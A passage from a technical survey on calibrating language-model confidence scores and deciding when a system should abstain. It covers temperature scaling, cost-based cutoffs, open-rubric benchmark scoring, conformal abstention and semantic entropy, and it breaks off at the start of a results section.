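A more flexible correction must therefore either be nonlinear or accept that some answers may change. For a very accurate classifier, changing answers is mostly a risk, and Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling in that case. But if a model picks the first option on a list too often, an offset could correct some mistakes that changing the temperature cannot.

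### Comparing different questions

A cutoff compares confidence across questions, and the literature often overstates what temperature preserves in that comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says temperature scaling preserves the "ranking of predictions", meaning the top choice within a question. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) makes the stronger claim that temperature scaling does not change the ranking of inputs by their softmax score, which is true with two options but not in general.

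With two options, confidence at a given temperature depends only on the gap between the logits, so the question with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. A cutoff of 0.80 at T = 1 releases the same cases as a cutoff of 0.67 at T = 2. If a developer has set the cutoff on labelled cases, fitting a temperature and moving the cutoff to match changes no decisions.

With three or more options, the confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the general formula:

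confidence at T = 1 / (1 + Σ rⱼ^(1/T))

Here rⱼ is the probability of option j divided by that of the top option at T = 1, and the sum runs over all the options except the top one. Two questions can swap places because their sums grow at different rates:

| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | 0.51, 0.4898, 0.0002 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 |
| Question B | 0.63, 0.185, 0.185 | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 |

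Raising the temperature adds little probability to question A's one close rival, which was already almost level with the top answer, but adds a lot to both of question B's weak rivals. Above about T = 1.7, A's top answer is therefore more probable than B's. At T = 1, a cutoff of 0.60 releases B and withholds A. At T = 2, a cutoff of 0.49 releases A and withholds B, and no cutoff can release B without also releasing A.

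*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, A, B and C, in which changing the temperature changes how the images rank by confidence. From most to least confident, the order is A, B, C at T = 1; B, A, C at T = 0.3; and A, C, B at T = 3.

The fitting procedure is not designed to improve the order of the scores, so a swap may help or hurt. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the effect is inherently limited, and in practice it is usually small, but it is still worth checking. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports the area under the risk-coverage curve before and after scaling to check for it. A developer should choose the cutoff after setting the temperature, because an old cutoff may have no exact equivalent on the new scores.

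The number of options depends on where the score comes from. A yes-or-no check has two, and so does a stated percentage that the developer treats as the probability of being right. With only two options, changing the temperature cannot change how answers rank by confidence. A multiple-choice question usually has four or five options, and a next-token prediction has one for every token in the vocabulary.

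### Text of more than one token

A language model's software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Tempering a whole answer is a different operation, which would require raising the probability of every complete text to the power 1/T and then dividing by the sum of the results so that they add up to one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, which is too many to add up directly.

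Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that the two operations are equivalent "a common misconception". Their example has two tokens, a and b, and answers of two tokens each. The answer "aa" never occurs. After rescaling their figures to add up to one, the other three answers have these probabilities:

| Answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5, whole answers | T = 0.5, token by token | T = 0.25, token by token |
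| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable answer, "ab", more probable when applied to whole answers but less probable when applied token by token. By T = 0.25, the token-by-token method makes "ab" less probable than either of the other two answers. Both of those start with b, which is the first token in 56% of texts, and a low temperature favours b regardless of what follows.

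*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference between token-level temperature and whole-answer tempering to the rescaling at each step. After a first token b, the second token is a or b, each with a probability of 0.5. At T = 0.5, token-level temperature squares these to 0.25 and rescales them to 0.5, so the answers "ba" and "bb" lose no combined probability by being split. Whole-answer tempering rescales only once, after squaring the probabilities of complete answers, so the split still reduces their combined probability.

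*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the gap between the two methods therefore depends on how concentrated the continuations of each token are. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the methods coincide on the last token, which has no continuations. In the worst case, the two distributions are almost disjoint, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026, not Karan and Du's paper of the same title) constructs an example using texts of just two tokens.

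So changing the temperature preserves the ranking of possible tokens at each step, but not necessarily the ranking of whole answers. If "ab" is correct, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.25 reduces the share of correct answers from 44% to 29%. With other probabilities, it could increase that share. Lowering the temperature can also unexpectedly reduce agreement between repeated samples, which developers often use as a confidence score. Here, the chance that two samples match falls slightly, from 35% to 34%, when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5.

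Raising the temperature can even lower the entropy of the text. Mattei and Loureiro show this with another pair of tokens, 0 and 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 0.51, which is close to a coin flip. If the first token is 0, the second is 1 with probability 0.01, so it is almost certainly 0. The entropy of the pair is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second:

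| Temperature | Chance that the first token is 1 | Entropy of first token | Average entropy of second token | Total (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| T = 1 | 0.510 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| T = 2 | 0.505 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the total from about 1.07 to 1.05. At T = 0.2, the first token is 1 more often, and the second token is hard to predict after a 1. At T = 0.5, more texts follow the predictable branch. Above T = 0.5, that branch becomes less predictable, and the total rises again.

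Something similar could happen if a chatbot's first token decides between a stock refusal and an improvised explanation. If the explanation is slightly more probable, lowering the temperature produces more explanations, and the replies as a group may become more varied. But the drop in the example is only 0.02 nats, and the model was built to show the effect. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real language models.

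One way to approximate whole-answer tempering is Karan and Du's method, which writes a draft, repeatedly regenerates parts of it, and accepts or rejects each change according to the probabilities of the old and new versions. Karan and Du report that it improves reasoning, but it generates far more tokens than it keeps.

### One number for different kinds of error

A fitted temperature is a compromise over all the labelled questions, and the compromise can be poor. Imagine a model that answers equal numbers of legal and arithmetic questions, always choosing between two options:

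| | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at fitted T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Fitting a separate temperature to each group gives T = 2.6 for the legal questions and T = 0.39 for the arithmetic ones. Minimizing cross-entropy on the combined set gives T ≈ 1.6, because the loss penalizes confident legal mistakes heavily. At that temperature, the legal scores are still 10 points too high, and the arithmetic scores go from 20 points too low to 27 points too low. Matching average confidence to accuracy would leave T at 1, since both are already 0.80. At any shared temperature, the legal answers score higher than the arithmetic ones, so a cutoff would withhold the arithmetic answers first, even though they are more reliable.

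*Chinese Decision* (2026) documents a milder case in a family of models built to return decisions with probabilities. For one model, a single temperature improved the average over all decisions and reduced overconfidence on general decisions from 3.0 points to 1.4. However, its medical decisions, which had been calibrated on average, became underconfident by 1.1 points, and its financial decisions became underconfident by 2.0.

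Knowing the task is not always enough to choose a better temperature. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* compared three ways of fitting temperatures to 14 combinations of model and task. The average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for all of them, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each combination. In those tests, a temperature fitted to one model was of little use for another model doing the same task.

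Even for questions of a single kind, changing the temperature may not be enough to correct a model's confidence. Berta and colleagues work through a simple case, in which the measurements for two classes follow bell curves with different means and spreads. If z is the logarithm of the odds that a basic linear classifier gives to one class, the correct log-odds are az² + bz + c. Changing the temperature adjusts only b. If the spreads are equal, the squared term drops out, but c may remain.

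*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves a stronger negative result for classifiers that fit every training example with high confidence, on data where pairs of classes overlap. In an overlap, the true probability is 50% for each of two classes, but the classifier is confident of one. Raising the temperature enough to remove the false confidence spreads the probability over all the classes, including hundreds that are plainly wrong. With many classes, the resulting probabilities are asymptotically no better than random guessing, even if the developer chooses the temperature knowing the true probabilities.

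Chidambaram and Ge show that training on blended pairs of examples can avoid the problem. Their proof assumes the classifier has fitted its training data completely. That assumption suits many image classifiers better than a large language model, which may see much of its training text only once.

Richer corrections have more numbers to fit:

| Correction | What the developer fits | 4 options | 100 options | 1,000 options |
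| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | One multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | A multiplier and an offset per option | 8 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | A full table of weights, plus offsets | 20 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
| Quadratic | The same, plus weights for products of logits | 84 | 1,010,100 | 1,001,001,000 |

Corrections with more parameters overfit when there are few labelled examples. Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling on an image task with 100 classes and 5,000 labelled images, and one network's ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. With 1,000 classes, the fit failed to converge. Berta and colleagues got better results by fitting a temperature first and then penalising every further adjustment, more heavily when labelled data are scarce. On 65 tabular datasets, their version of matrix scaling was the only method that beat all the others by a statistically significant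 margin. The number of weights looks modest for four-option questions, but a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require ten billion in the matrix alone.

Improving calibration can also worsen the ranking that a cutoff needs. Rabanser and Papernot advise against vector scaling for systems that withhold answers, citing experiments in which it lowered AUROC. They also advise against histogram binning for these systems, because it replaces all the scores in a range with a single number, so a cutoff can no longer separate cases within that range.

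Corrections that use only the model's output cannot fix some errors, such as those of the flat model that gave every answer the same confidence. If the legal and arithmetic questions had all received a confidence of 0.80, the ECE would be zero, but the probabilities would not distinguish the two groups. Berta and colleagues call this kind of loss refinement error and note that recalibration cannot reduce it.

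Separating the questions on which a model is overconfident from those on which it is underconfident takes information about the questions themselves. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses the inputs to learn where a model is over- or underconfident, then corrects its confidence separately in each region. In that study, corrections based on confidence alone improved calibration overall but often worsened it for groups that had been well calibrated. Other researchers train a network to set a temperature for each input.

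A developer can do something similar by hand by fitting one temperature per topic, provided there are enough labelled cases. If 400 cases are spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic has only 20. If the model is right 95% of the time, about seven topics will contain no mistakes, and their fitted temperatures will go to zero.

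## When a confidence cutoff is the right rule

After correcting the confidence scores as far as the labelled cases allow, a developer still has to decide how high a score must be before the system answers. The developer can base this cutoff on how harmful a mistake would be, which requires scores that are accurate probabilities, at least near the cutoff. Alternatively, the developer can choose the cutoff to meet a target error rate, which requires only labelled cases and scores that rank answers reasonably well.

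### Setting the cutoff from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

Answering has a positive expected value when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above c/(1 + c), where c is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. With c = 3, the cutoff is 0.75. If a shop's chatbot saves £2 of staff time with each right answer about refunds and loses £38 with each wrong one, c is 19 and the cutoff is 0.95. If a wrong answer does no harm, the cutoff is zero and the system should always guess.

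If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a higher expected score than the cutoff rule. When a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). Each question is a separate choice, so answering only when that score is above 0 gives the largest expected total.

The formula can also be reversed: if a right answer earns one point, a cutoff of t implies a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If Amazon Lex's scores were probabilities, which AWS doesn't claim, its default cutoff of 0.4 would suit a business that loses two thirds of a point on a wrong answer. Few banks would set the penalty that low for a wrong answer about a lost card.

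Chow's 1970 rejection rule is the same rule in different units. It assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake, 0 to a right answer and d to rejecting a case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule as rejecting when the top option's probability is at most 1 − d. Under the points system above, abstaining loses 1 relative to a right answer, and a wrong answer loses 1 + c. Dividing both losses by 1 + c gives d = 1/(1 + c), so the cutoff is again c/(1 + c). The paper lets d vary between inputs, so a bot could have one cutoff for questions about opening hours and a much higher one for questions about refunds.

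Chow's rule can avoid bad decisions even when scores are poorly calibrated over most of the scale, provided they fall on the correct side of the cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with d = 0.2, the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above 0.80. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

In practice, abstaining is rarely worth exactly 0. If it is worth v points, the cutoff becomes (c + v)/(1 + c). Suppose c is again 3, a reviewer is right 95% of the time, and we deduct half a point per case for the reviewer's time. Handing a case over is then worth 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.50 = 0.30, which raises the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.825. If there is no reviewer and we deduct 0.2 points for annoying a customer with each refusal, v is −0.2 and the cutoff drops from 0.75 to 0.70.

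### Stating the cutoff in a test

Most tests of language models set c at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that this helps explain why models keep guessing after post-training, since developers choose models and methods partly by these scores.

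"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the cutoff in each test question. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which must be an error, because the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the cutoff at 0.67.

The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses 3. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a test with stated scoring an "open rubric". They also offer an equivalent wording they find easier to follow, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a mistake earns 0.

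The paper reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and their ranking depends on how wrong answers are scored. When no rubric was stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. When the instructions said that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

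Kalai and colleagues also tested whether stated scoring would reward a method for reducing errors. The method asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On plain questions, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a team optimizing for accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result doesn't show a benefit from abstention. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method and would have done better by never answering.

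Some follow-up work doesn't disclose the penalty to the systems being tested. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial document-search assistants this way, with a penalty of 4, equivalent to a cutoff of 0.80. This measures the behaviour customers get, but it can't separate overconfidence from a different choice of cutoff. A product designed for a cutoff of 0.50 would lose points even if it estimated its own accuracy perfectly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does state the penalty, which is up to 100 points for a wrong answer, equivalent to a cutoff of 0.99.

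The same arithmetic applies when developers use penalties in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model one fixed cutoff. Its method instead trains a model to follow whatever confidence target it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes a further distinction: a model may abstain more as the penalty rises without applying the stated cutoff.

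Stating the scoring rule makes a test fair, but someone still has to choose the confidence threshold, t. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify one, and that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the case. For example, making up a lift's capacity does more harm than making up what an acronym stands for.

### When the scores are wrong

Suppose a system gives a batch of answers a confidence of 0.90, but only 60% are right. With c = 3, the rule releases them because the expected score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points per answer, but the actual average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The opposite error is less visible. If answers with a confidence of 0.60 are right 90% of the time, the rule withholds them and the system forgoes an average of 0.6 points per answer.

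The 200 invented answers from the first section show the same problem at a higher penalty. With c = 9, the cutoff is 0.90, and 80 answers pass with an average confidence of 0.97. If that confidence were accurate, they would earn about 56 points. But 68 are right and 12 are wrong, so they earn 68 − 108 = −40 points.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate cutoff for each class. Separate cutoffs would help with the legal and arithmetic questions in the previous section, where the model was overconfident on one topic and underconfident on the other. For each topic, the developer can use labelled cases to look for the score above which answering is better than abstaining, whatever that score is.

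### Choosing a cutoff for a target error rate

The harm done by a wrong decision can be hard to put into numbers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and has the developer set a maximum error rate instead. It builds on *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage for problems in which a perfect classifier exists.

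A cutoff is the right kind of rule for this goal too. If a system answers one question and withholds another that it is more likely to get right, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors and leaves coverage unchanged. Repeating this until no such pairs remain produces a cutoff, apart from ties. The argument depends only on the order of the probabilities, which is why a cutoff worked for the inflated model in the first section.

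What remains is to find the cutoff from a limited number of labelled cases. Suppose 300 labelled cases score above a proposed cutoff and the system gets all of them right. The true error rate may still not be zero. If it is b, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − b)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the cases support an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If errors do occur, the same reasoning uses the binomial probability of seeing that many or fewer. The result is the exact bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

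Only accepted cases count towards the 300 needed for a 1% bound on the error rate, so at 40% coverage the developer has to label about 750 cases. If the model gets one accepted case wrong, the same bound requires 473 accepted cases instead of 299.

Trying many cutoffs on the same cases and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of cutoffs:

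| Errors in 300 accepted cases | Observed error rate | Upper bound, one cutoff | Upper bound, 20 cutoffs tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.9% |

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which decides which claims about an image a model should assert, sets the procedure out clearly:

1. Fix a list of possible cutoffs before looking at the labelled cases.
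2. For each cutoff, count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute the upper bound on the error rate, corrected for the length of the list.
4. Use the lowest cutoff whose bound is within the target. If none passes, abstain on everything.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's version needs a smaller correction because it tests fewer cutoffs, only 13 for 5,000 cases. It starts in the middle of the sorted scores, then moves down if the bound meets the target and up if it doesn't. The search can miss an acceptable cutoff, because the error rate among accepted cases doesn't always fall as the cutoff rises. On a standard set of small photographs, they set a target error rate of 1% and allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it. The network, which was wrong on about 6.5% of all images, answered 79% of the test cases and got 0.92% of those wrong.

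The strongest argument for a confidence cutoff is that a developer can add one to a finished model without retraining it, using any score that ranks answers, and can check the error rate with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled cases. The bound on the error rate doesn't require the model to represent its own uncertainty in any way beyond that score.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled cases to limit errors without assuming anything about how the model works. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to the decision whether to answer. In the simplest version of their method:

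1. The model answers each question once at temperature 0, then ten more times at temperature 0.9.
2. The model judges how many of the ten extra answers match the first. That count is the confidence score.
3. The developer runs this on n questions with known answers and marks each first answer right or wrong.
4. The developer picks the lowest cutoff that satisfies (wrong answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the target.

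With 999 labelled questions and a target of 5%, the cutoff may release up to 49 wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, no cutoff can meet that target, because the calculation adds 1 to both the number of wrong answers and the number of questions, which gives a rate above 5% even when no wrong answers are released.

The 1 counts the next question as if the system were certain to get it wrong. If the developer already had that question and its answer, they could choose the lowest cutoff that kept wrong releases to at most a fraction α of all n + 1 questions. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely, the new one is no more likely than any other to be among the errors, so its chance of being a wrong release is at most α. The real cutoff is at least as strict as this one because the developer sets it by counting the new question as an error.

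The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the system then has to abstain more often. In the experiments with Google's Gemini Pro, log-probabilities did about as well as match counts on short answers but considerably worse on a dataset with many long ones.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of labelled questions the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a cutoff that is too low. An average of 5% still allows up to a one-in-ten chance that the true rate is 50% or more. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also test versions with upper confidence bounds like those in the table above, which limit the chance that the cutoff is too low.

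More importantly for users, the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In the invented set of 200, a cutoff of 0.90 releases 80 answers, 12 of them wrong. Those mistakes are 6% of all questions but 15% of the answers a customer sees. A developer who wants to limit the error rate among released answers needs a different guarantee.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the simple formula can't guarantee a limit on the error rate among released answers, because its proof requires that the loss never rise as the cutoff rises. If a system releases ten answers, one of them wrong, and a higher cutoff removes five of the right ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. The paper instead offers a weaker guarantee, which holds as the number of labelled cases grows, and cites an earlier method, COIN, that uses upper confidence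 bounds.

Other conformal methods for language models limit different kinds of error. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the error rate among accepted answers with the guarantee of Conformal Language Modeling, a method that returns a set of answers containing at least one acceptable one. A set of five answers can meet that guarantee even if four are wrong. Anyone buying a system with "conformal guarantees" should ask whether the stated percentage refers to individual accepted answers, sets of answers, or something else.

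If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions, any method that limits the error rate among the answers it gives to a lower target α must withhold some answers. Even if it withheld only wrong answers, it would have to abstain on (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that, to reach a 10% target on a task of finding names in text, a large model with a 24% error rate must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases, and a smaller model with a 42% error rate on at least 35.6%. When confidence ranks answers imperfectly, the system must abstain more often than this minimum. The invented answers have an error rate of 27%, so the minimum for a 10% target is 19%, but 15% of the answers in their top bin are wrong, and none of the cutoffs in that example reaches the target.

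### What an average hides

These guarantees all assume that the labelled cases and future ones come from the same source, and they hold only on average. Suppose 95% of a system's released answers are in English, with 2% wrong, and 5% are in Swahili, with 30% wrong. The overall error rate is 3.4%, so the system meets a 5% target while nearly a third of its Swahili answers are wrong. If the Swahili share later rises to 25%, the overall error rate rises to 9% with the same model and cutoff.

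Knowing the language helps with that example, but questions within each language still vary in difficulty. A 5% error guarantee applies to answers overall, so a particular answer may have less than a 95% chance of being right. An answer about an obscure village may be almost certainly wrong and still be one of the few errors the target allows.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses guarantees for separate groups. The simplest way to get them is to repeat the whole procedure for each group. Bounding the error rate at 1% with 95% confidence then requires at least 299 labelled, accepted cases per group, or nearly 6,000 for 20 groups, even if the model makes no mistakes on them.

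Shifts over time are harder to handle because the developer may not know about them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its cutoffs on held-out cases but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee under such shifts. Labelling a random sample of recently released answers every month would reveal a rise in the error rate, but only after some users had received wrong answers.

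The labels can be wrong as well. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), which studies systems that turn questions into database queries, finds that the reported risk depends on which test of correctness supplies the labels. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found a similar problem with long answers. They checked 100 automatic gradings by hand and found that a common word-overlap measure had got 45 wrong. Using the language model as the grader, with a suitably strict threshold, reduced the mistakes to 4. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points above the measured one, so a target of 5% on that dataset allows a true rate of about 10%.

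## What a token probability leaves out about the truth of an answer

The bounds in the previous section hold for any confidence score, but a system that uses a poor score can meet them only by withholding many answers. When an API returns log-probabilities, the easiest score to get is the probability of the answer's tokens. This is the chance that the model would write those tokens after that prompt, and it can be very different from the chance that the answer is true.

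### When every option is wrong

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when a village got its first post office and offers 1851, 1862 and 1874, but the right year is 1903. If the model's logits are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 1851 a probability of 0.67. Adding 100 to all three logits wouldn't change this, as explained in the first section. The three probabilities must add up to one, so they can't all be low even though all three answers are wrong. Since 0.67 is above a cutoff of 0.60, the system would release 1851 as its answer.

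Adding "none of these" as a fourth option helps only if the model gives it a high logit. With a logit of 3, the new option gets a probability of 0.64, and the answer 1851 drops to 0.24. With a logit of −1, the new option gets 0.03 and 1851 stays at 0.64. Similarly, a model that writes freely can begin with "I don't know" only if it gives those words enough probability.

Some researchers therefore use the logits before the softmax removes their overall level. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) argues that the softmax discards the strength of the evidence behind the options. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) measures that strength by setting negative logits to zero and adding up the largest ones. The total is 3 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and 303 for logits of 102, 101 and 100, although the softmax gives both sets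 the same probabilities.

The weakness of this approach is that the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not directly favour one set of logits over another that gives the same probabilities. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also uses logits to estimate uncertainty, but concedes that their size is informative only because of side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the network.

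### Wording and length

A model can also spread its probability over several wordings of one answer. Here are invented probabilities for two questions:

| Probability | What is the capital of France? | When did the village get its first post office? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Paris | 1851 |
| 0.3 | It is Paris | 1862 |
| 0.1 | Paris, France | 1874 |
| 0.1 | Lyon | 1880 |
| **Most probable meaning** | **0.9** | **0.5** |

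In both columns, the most probable wording has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy over wordings is 1.17 nats. A cutoff of 0.80 on the top wording would withhold both answers, although the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9.

A model can split the probability of one answer between different tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives the examples of "Paris" and "paris", and of "St" and "Saint". A low probability for the token that the model wrote may therefore mean only that the model could have written the same answer another way.

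Multiplying the token probabilities also penalises long answers. A correct sentence of 20 tokens at 0.95 each scores 0.36, while a two-token guess at 0.70 each scores 0.49. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, correct for length with the geometric mean. They report that this has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification, since it assumes that longer answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones.

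As in the Whisper example, averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the model answers the post office question with just "1874", at a probability of 0.25, the score is 0.25. If it instead writes a 12-token sentence in which the year still has a probability of 0.25 and every other token has 0.99, the joint probability is 0.22, but the geometric mean is 0.88. Asking for full sentences would therefore raise the confidence score from 0.25 to 0.88, even though the year would be no more likely to be right.

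### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Each token's probability depends on the text before it, including any mistakes in that text. Suppose a model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 12 boxes of 8 and gives away 20. In 70% of its attempts, the model correctly works out that there were 96 pens and answers 76. In the other 30%, it writes that 12 × 8 = 86 and answers 66. Subtracting 20 is easy, so the final number has a probability of 0.99 in both cases.

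A cutoff on the final number can't separate the right attempts from the wrong ones. The probability that the model will answer 76 before it has written any reasoning is a sum over all the chains of reasoning it might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

Here that is 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69. Computing the sum exactly would mean going through every possible chain, but a developer can estimate it by running the model several times and counting how often each answer appears.

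*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the claims in long answers by Qwen3 models against the web. Token entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim but fell by half within one token, and further unsupported claims often followed. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall.

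Chakrabarti found the same pattern within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so harder topics alone don't explain it. Difficult facts may still cluster within an answer, which would produce some of the same effect.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

The main repair for the wording problem is to sample several answers and count meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy:

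1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. A second model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, checks whether one answer implies another and the other way round, given the question. If both hold, the two answers go in the same group.
3. The program adds up the length-adjusted probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescales the totals so that they add up to one.
4. It computes the entropy over the groups.

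A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group instead of their probabilities, so it works with any API that returns text. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. If ten samples match the proportions in the table above, the Paris question has one group of nine answers and another with a single answer, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats. The post office question has four groups, and its entropy is still 1.17 nats.

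The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily between runs. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school mathematics, with 400 test questions from each set. They left out the source passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

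For longer texts, the program first has to divide the answer into separate claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy again ranked errors better than asking the model directly, although asking directly was slightly more accurate after the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

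The grouping step also makes mistakes. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard entailment models often separate "20" from "twenty" and sometimes treat nearby dates as the same. Its method converts numbers and dates to a standard format before grouping.

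Most of the extra computation goes into generating the additional answers. Ten samples require about ten times as much output as one answer. They also require 45 pairwise comparisons, but a much smaller model can do those. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for one model and found that error ranking barely changed, while calibration improved up to about ten samples. A developer who only needs a cutoff can therefore probably use five.

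### Later tests

Semantic entropy did much worse in a larger comparison. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets and four newer open models, with five samples per question for the methods that need them. These are the average AUROCs on question answering:

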